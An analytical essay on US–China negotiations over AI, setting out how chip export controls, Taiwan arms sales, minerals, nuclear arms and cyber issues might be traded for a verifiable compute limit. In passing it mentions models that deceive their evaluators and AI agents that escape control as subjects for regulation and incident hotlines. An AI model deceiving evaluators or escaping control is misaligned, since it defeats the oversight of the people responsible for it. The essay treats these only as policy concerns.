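The United States and China are negotiating over AI, chips, tariffs, minerals, Taiwan and nuclear arms at the same time, and each has sometimes made progress on one subject depend on another. None of their agreements on AI so far limits how much computing power either side may use.

### The record since 2024

American and Chinese officials held a first high-level discussion of AI risks near San Francisco in 2023 and met again in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls. Former Biden administration officials have said China tied progress on AI safety to the removal of those controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took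 a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). These accounts come largely from the American side, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and other software.

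Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China had suggested that Bessent and a Chinese vice-finance minister lead the talks, according to The Business Times' *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*, although neither the US Treasury nor China's finance ministry specialises in AI.

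Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 30 August a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television set terms for US–China AI talks. The account often signals official thinking. It said Washington would first have to prove that American AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The two sides would also have to agree on which issues are real security threats and which are only technological competition.

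China counts Bessent's meeting with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. The Chinese commerce ministry described it as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The meeting led to a plan for further talks and for a channel through which each government could warn the other of AI incidents. Both governments announced these at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious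 enough for the channel.

The next meeting was due in November. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later the meeting had not taken place, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had. Some news reports call the November meeting the first dialogue, presumably because they count the New York session as preparation.

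Meanwhile, the dispute over chips intensified again. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States or obtaining them through Singapore and several other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports.

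Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments have not said what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds might satisfy the wording.

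### Explicit links and inferred ones

The table separates links that a government made from links that observers have drawn.

| Date | Subjects | Who made the link | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI safety and export controls | Chinese officials, by American accounts | Explicit, but private |
| May 2026 | Arms for Taiwan and an unnamed Chinese concession | Trump, in a television interview | Explicit, with no stated price |
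| August 2026 | AI talks and equal rules for American companies | A semi-official Chinese account | Explicit, but not a government statement |
| September 2026 | AI talks and trade talks | Both governments, by holding them together | Shared venue, with no stated condition |
| November 2026 | New chip rules and countermeasures | China's commerce ministry | Explicit, with no measure named |
| November 2026 | New chip rules and the AI dialogue | Journalists | Inferred |

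No government has publicly offered a compute limit in return for anything on this list.

In September, the United States declined to link chip controls to the other talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said controls adopted for national security were "off the table" in the trade talks, and that nobody had raised export controls in the AI talks in New York. The Sentinel's *Trump Welcomes Xi to White House, Hails ‘Great Friendship’ and Trade Progress* reports that US officials had also ruled out trading the controls for concessions.

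China's silence on the subject is harder to interpret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing has become more comfortable with the existing controls as China has made progress in producing its own chips. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks Beijing probably sought private assurances that no new controls were coming. He also thinks neither government will admit to progress toward a deal on chips, because any deal would look like a concession at home. If Triolo is right, public statements are weak evidence of what the two sides are willing to trade.

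China can also use a general formula, "strategic stability", to connect almost any issue to the whole relationship. In September both governments agreed to build strategic stability on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained that this includes respecting each side's core interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, and China counts Taiwan among its own. Chatham House's *Trump’s approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) warned in May that Beijing could present any unwelcome American act over Taiwan as a violation of strategic stability. A compute agreement based on the same formula would therefore be linked to Taiwan, even though neither government had negotiated that link.

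### Does China see restraint as containment?

Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In May the Communist Party's main journal accused the West of building a systematic blockade around Chinese AI. On 14 September Reuters asked the foreign ministry about American calls to slow frontier development, and the spokesman replied that threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, interprets the reply as an objection to how Americans frame the issue, which leaves open what China thinks of any particular way to pace AI development.

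The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's plan for pacing includes blocking chip sales to China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was not trying to strangle China and was open to a bargain, but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). An agreement that froze each country's stock of chips at today's ratio would suit that aim, but it would be hard to reconcile with Wang's definition of fairness, under which neither side seeks absolute advantage over the other.

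Unlike an export control, a compute limit would also bind American companies, which are ahead and would have to give up more. China might therefore welcome a limit even if its leaders consider loss of control over AI a remote danger, as Sullivan believes they do. In that case, the United States would be the side needing compensation. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain of a compute shortage, and that some say they may never catch up. If China is behind only because it lacks chips, it may value a limit mainly because it would give China time to close the gap.

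The August demand for equal rules is easier to deal with because neither country has the strictest kind of oversight. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public, though regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms. A newer Chinese framework covers models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves, but it is only guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to follow a training run. Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside American laboratories is still a proposal. If Congress made such access compulsory, China would lose one reason to refuse talks, and the United States would have a domestic body that could help carry out a treaty.

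### The candidates compared

The table shows what each side could offer on five issues.

| Issue | The US could give | China could give | Can others check delivery? | Can the giver take it back? | Who else is affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Chips, rented computing or a halt to new controls | A compute limit and inspection | Yes for legal sales, less so after resale | Future sales, but not delivered chips | Chip makers, host countries in South-East Asia, the Netherlands, Japan |
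| Taiwan | Delayed arms sales or firmer words against independence | Less military pressure | Arms sales yes, intentions no | On paper, but not the lost time or trust | Taiwan, US allies, everyone who buys advanced chips |
| Minerals and tariffs | Lower tariffs | Steady export licences | Mostly, from customs data | Quickly | Farmers, manufacturers, other importers |
| Nuclear arms | Limits on warheads or missile defence | A slower build-up | Partly | Slowly | Russia, US allies |
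| Cyber operations | Warnings about software flaws | Action against hacking and model theft | Poorly | Promises yes, shared secrets no | Software users everywhere |

### Chip exports

Easing the chip controls would address the complaint that China raised in Geneva, but it would also undermine the agreement it was meant to secure. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which is about as fast as an H100. If China bought a million of them, its stock would grow from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 3 million. It could then complete a 10^27 FLOP training run on its whole stock in under ten days instead of two weeks, and inspectors would have about 50% more chips to monitor.

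The offer may also be less persuasive to Beijing than it would have been in 2024. Beijing resisted American efforts to sell it the H200 in 2026, then let only a few companies buy limited numbers. Bessent described a "paucity of orders". The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

China reacts much more strongly to new export controls than to old ones. Triolo says Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Beijing might therefore value a promise of no new controls more than permission to buy older chips, and such a promise would not add to China's stock of chips.

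But Trump could not make that promise alone. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to follow American limits on selling chip-making machines to China. Senators have attached it to the annual defence bill, which makes it more likely to pass. Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, said before the May summit that Beijing had a crucial window to get Washington to stop the bill. Stopping it would also make a compute agreement harder to verify, because with more machines China could make more chips in its own factories, and inspectors would then need access to them. A machine can produce chips for years, so this concession would be harder to undo than a single shipment of chips.

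If the United States sold chips as part of a deal, it could deliver them in instalments. Suppose it sold a million H200s in 20 monthly lots of 50,000 and released each lot only after inspectors had found all the earlier chips at declared sites. If China stopped cooperating after the fifteenth lot, it would keep 750,000 chips and lose only the last 250,000. The incentive to comply shrinks with every delivery, so the sales would have to continue for as long as the limit did. The United States could keep China's total from growing by requiring an old chip back for every new one.

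Rented computing avoids most of these problems. Like access to finished models, it would give China no hardware to keep, and the chips would stay in a data centre that inspectors can visit. The rules of 16 November restrict this kind of access. They have a clear purpose while no compute limit exists, because without them a Chinese company could use rented chips to train a frontier model. A compute agreement with checks on every large training run would weaken that reason, and Washington could offer to relax the rules in return for inspections.

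Some Americans would keep or tighten the export controls for now and use them as leverage later. They argue that a larger lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken, and that lifting the controls before China accepted any limit would give away something China once asked for. Chinese laboratories are short of compute, which suggests that the controls have some effect.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian questions whether this strategy would ever lead to a slowdown. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet many Americans still see China as catching up, partly because they treat its strengths in other areas as signs of progress at the frontier. Without agreement on how large a lead is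 enough, the United States could keep trying to get further ahead and postpone restraint indefinitely.

The controls also work as leverage only if China believes that compliance would get them relaxed. As long as Washington says they are not negotiable, China has no reason to make concessions in return for their removal. Washington could test the strategy with little to lose by making a specific offer, such as letting a particular rule lapse once inspectors have access to all declared sites. Waiting would weaken its position, because the controls lose value as China makes more of its own chips.

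### Taiwan

Taiwan matters to a compute agreement in two ways. China calls it the most important issue in its relationship with the United States, according to The Next Web's *Trump calls Taiwan arms deal a "negotiating chip"*. It is also home to TSMC's main factories, where inspectors would have to count new chips.

The United States could offer to withhold the $14 billion arms package that Trump called a "negotiating chip". Congress approved the package, which includes air-defence missiles and anti-tank weapons, in January 2026. Drezner reports that after the May summit Trump was holding it back and said "it depends on China", but did not say what China would have to do. Drezner thinks the aim was trade, because Trump had been pressing China to buy American aircraft and farm goods. There is no sign that Trump was seeking a compute limit.

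Washington could also change how it states its position on Taiwanese independence. Reports before the summit suggested that China wanted the United States to say that it opposes independence, rather than that it does not support it. In Shenzhen, Trump kept to the existing wording and again said that the United States does not support independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

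One argument for withholding the arms is that China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, so Trump might also have lost the AI dialogue if he had approved the package in May. Chatham House notes that he had already deferred the sale once to avoid derailing the summit. Drezner is critical of linking issues in this way but accepts that it can make sense for a country with a lot of leverage on many issues.

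In *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales*, Doshi argues that the delay is a strategic error. The arms are meant to make a blockade or invasion too costly, and a pause weakens that deterrent and invites China to ask for more. The pause also breaks with the Six Assurances of 1982, in which the Reagan administration said it had not agreed to consult China on arms sales to Taiwan. Inside Taiwan, it helps politicians who oppose paying for weapons before Washington has formally approved them. Doshi cites a survey in which 34% of Taiwanese respondents considered the United States credible, down from 45% in 2021. The survey does not isolate the effect of the pause, but 60% of respondents saw arms sales as a sign of American commitment.

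Chatham House expects further Chinese demands, such as an end to visits to Taiwan by American cabinet members or to stopovers in the United States by Taiwan's president. It also fears that allies who see Taiwan's security as negotiable will look for other protection, possibly including nuclear weapons. Doshi reports similar worries in Japan, Australia, the Philippines and South Korea. These are predictions, but they concern governments whose help a compute agreement would need. South Korea makes most of the memory for AI chips, and Japan makes some of the chipmaking machines.

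Withholding arms would also be poorly suited to deterring a breach of the compute limit. Suppose the United States agreed to withhold the arms for as long as China obeyed the limit. If China broke it, Washington could approve the sale the same day, but the weapons would take years to arrive, while a prohibited training run might take days. China would also have benefited from years of a weaker Taiwan in the meantime.

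Of the five issues, Taiwan is the least suitable as a concession. An agreement that weakened the island's defences would also require Taiwan's government to admit inspectors to TSMC's factories, and it could refuse. If China later took Taiwan by force, it would either gain control of the most important site for monitoring new chips or destroy it in the process. The United States and China could still make a narrower promise not to disrupt chip production there, which would protect the monitoring system without reducing Taiwan's defences. China might resist even that if the text seemed to treat Taiwan as a separate party.

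### Minerals and tariffs

China imposed export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and supplies to the United States and other countries fell, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. The Busan truce paused the escalation, and in September the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. They also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, such as farm products and toys, but by the Shenzhen meeting they had not set a date for the cuts to start.

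These measures are easy to reverse, and both sides can observe most of them. A government can restore a tariff within days, and customs data show how much of a mineral has crossed the border. Licences are harder to judge, because officials can delay them and blame paperwork. The White House fact sheet from September, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says the two countries were still working on American concerns about shortages.

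Tariff relief on this scale is too small to deter cheating on AI. If tariffs on the agreed goods fell by ten percentage points, importers in each country would save at most $3 billion a year, while OpenAI alone was valued at nearly $800 billion in May. Mineral supplies matter more, since a factory without a vital part may have to stop production. Restricting mineral exports would give China a strong response to an American breach, but it would also hurt importers in countries outside the dispute.

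China seems more likely to use minerals against chip controls. Triolo expects it to answer new American restrictions by expanding its controls on rare earths and the equipment for processing them. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If the same minerals were also used to enforce a compute limit, China could cut off exports in a dispute over chip-making machines before anyone had broken the limit, and the penalty would no longer be available.

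Trade talks may be more useful for starting an AI agreement. The 2025 South China Morning Post article that urged the two countries to sign a conditional AI treaty described their renewed trade talks as an opening. Officials did discuss AI while negotiating over trade in New York, which supports this slightly. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks easy deals on farm goods can build trust for harder subjects. However, buying soybeans requires no access to secret sites, so a successful farm deal is weak evidence that either side would accept inspectors in its data centres.

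The trade truce would also be a poor basis for a lasting compute limit, because the limit would lapse if the truce did. The latest extension was for only two months. If the governments kept renewing the truce every two months and each renewal had a 5% chance of failing, it would have a 26% chance of lapsing within a year.

### Nuclear arms

In May, Trump raised with Xi the idea of a nuclear arms pact between the United States, Russia and China, and said Xi was "very positive" about it. Trump called for three-way talks again in September, and a later joint statement by the three leaders covered nuclear risk reduction. None of this has produced a limit on weapons. China has long been unenthusiastic about a pact that would hold its arsenal to a fraction of the American and Russian ones.

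A simple trade of compute limits for warhead limits would be difficult because the United States is ahead in both areas. If each limit preserved the existing ratio, China would have to accept the lower number in both. The United States would have to make a concession in at least one area, such as limiting missile defences or agreeing not to widen its lead in chips.

China's nuclear build-up is a more promising issue to link to a compute agreement. China may fear that advanced AI could help the United States find or disable Chinese nuclear weapons, which would give China a reason to build more. A compute limit would reduce that fear, and China could slow its build-up in return. Each side would give up something that makes the other feel less secure. Neither government has proposed this exchange.

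Satellites could count many missile silos but not the warheads inside them, and neither side could easily check whether the other's command system relied on AI. New weapons take years to build, so a threat to build more would come too late to stop a training run. The compute limit would also depend on a nuclear agreement that included Russia, so a dispute over Ukraine could end the limit even if both Washington and Beijing wanted to keep it.

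The 2024 understanding on nuclear command and the Shenzhen understanding on military operations are much easier to agree on than a compute agreement. They restrict how armed forces use AI, leave both countries free to train any model, and require no inspection. They could exist alongside a compute agreement without depending on it.

### Cyber operations

Anthropic's Mythos model made cyber security the most pressing AI issue between the US and Chinese governments. Anthropic excluded China from early access to the model, and the research firm IDC China warned that this could leave Chinese organisations a generation behind in defence. In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models through distillation, but it did not say that Beijing had endorsed the campaigns.

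Each side could therefore offer something the other wants. The United States could warn China about dangerous software flaws that American models had found, and China could act against companies that steal or copy models. This exchange is directly relevant to a compute limit because a state that steals a model's weights does not need to train the model.

Compliance is hard to prove because a government can deny responsibility for hackers and may sometimes be telling the truth. Warning a government about a software flaw can also help it attack other countries before they have fixed the flaw, and the warning can't be taken back. The two sides could reduce this danger by sharing a flaw only when a fix is ready for everyone. That would also protect users in other countries, but it would make the information less valuable to China as a special reward.

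Some analysts suggest a promise to reduce malicious uses of AI, modelled on the 2015 US–China cyber agreement. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now thinks the negotiations behind that agreement put American companies at a disadvantage. The newspaper describes them as part of a pattern, along with China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing says it is behind and wins easier terms. American negotiators who remember that history would probably resist the argument that China needs a higher compute limit to catch up.

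### Separate talks or a single bargain

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University who has taken part in unofficial AI talks with Americans, suggests that discussing chip exports in separate meetings may create a better atmosphere. The two governments kept export controls out of their New York meeting, where they agreed on further AI talks, but the subject had dominated their earlier meeting in Geneva. These two meetings suggest that separation helps with modest aims, such as comparing safety tests, but they don't prove it, particularly since Mythos had given both sides a new reason to talk in 2026.

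A compute agreement could not keep chips out so completely, because its negotiators would have to decide how many each side may hold and how inspectors would track new ones. They would therefore also need to discuss chip sales. They could still leave Taiwan and nuclear weapons to other talks. Tariff cuts could be a modest reward under the kind of one-way tie described earlier.

Both governments may prefer to keep talking and sign nothing. In May Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington saw almost no support among American policymakers even for formal talks with China on AI governance. In Shenzhen Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also said it needs watching. Zhao thinks the most practical subjects for the dialogue are incident warnings, AI agents that escape control, and misuse by criminals and other non-state actors.

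An informal arrangement may be enough for these subjects. A government whose AI agents had escaped would often want to warn the other side that the escape was not an attack. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, suggests a hotline on which neither side assigns blame. But a hotline works only if someone answers, and American officials complain that China has often failed to pick up an existing military one.

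A compute limit requires more, including a written threshold, access for inspectors and probably the consent of the US Senate. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, the month the trade truce expires, and Democrats have signalled they will push for stricter chip controls. The United States may therefore find it harder to deliver on an offer to relax those controls just as the dialogue begins to reach subjects where such an offer could be useful.
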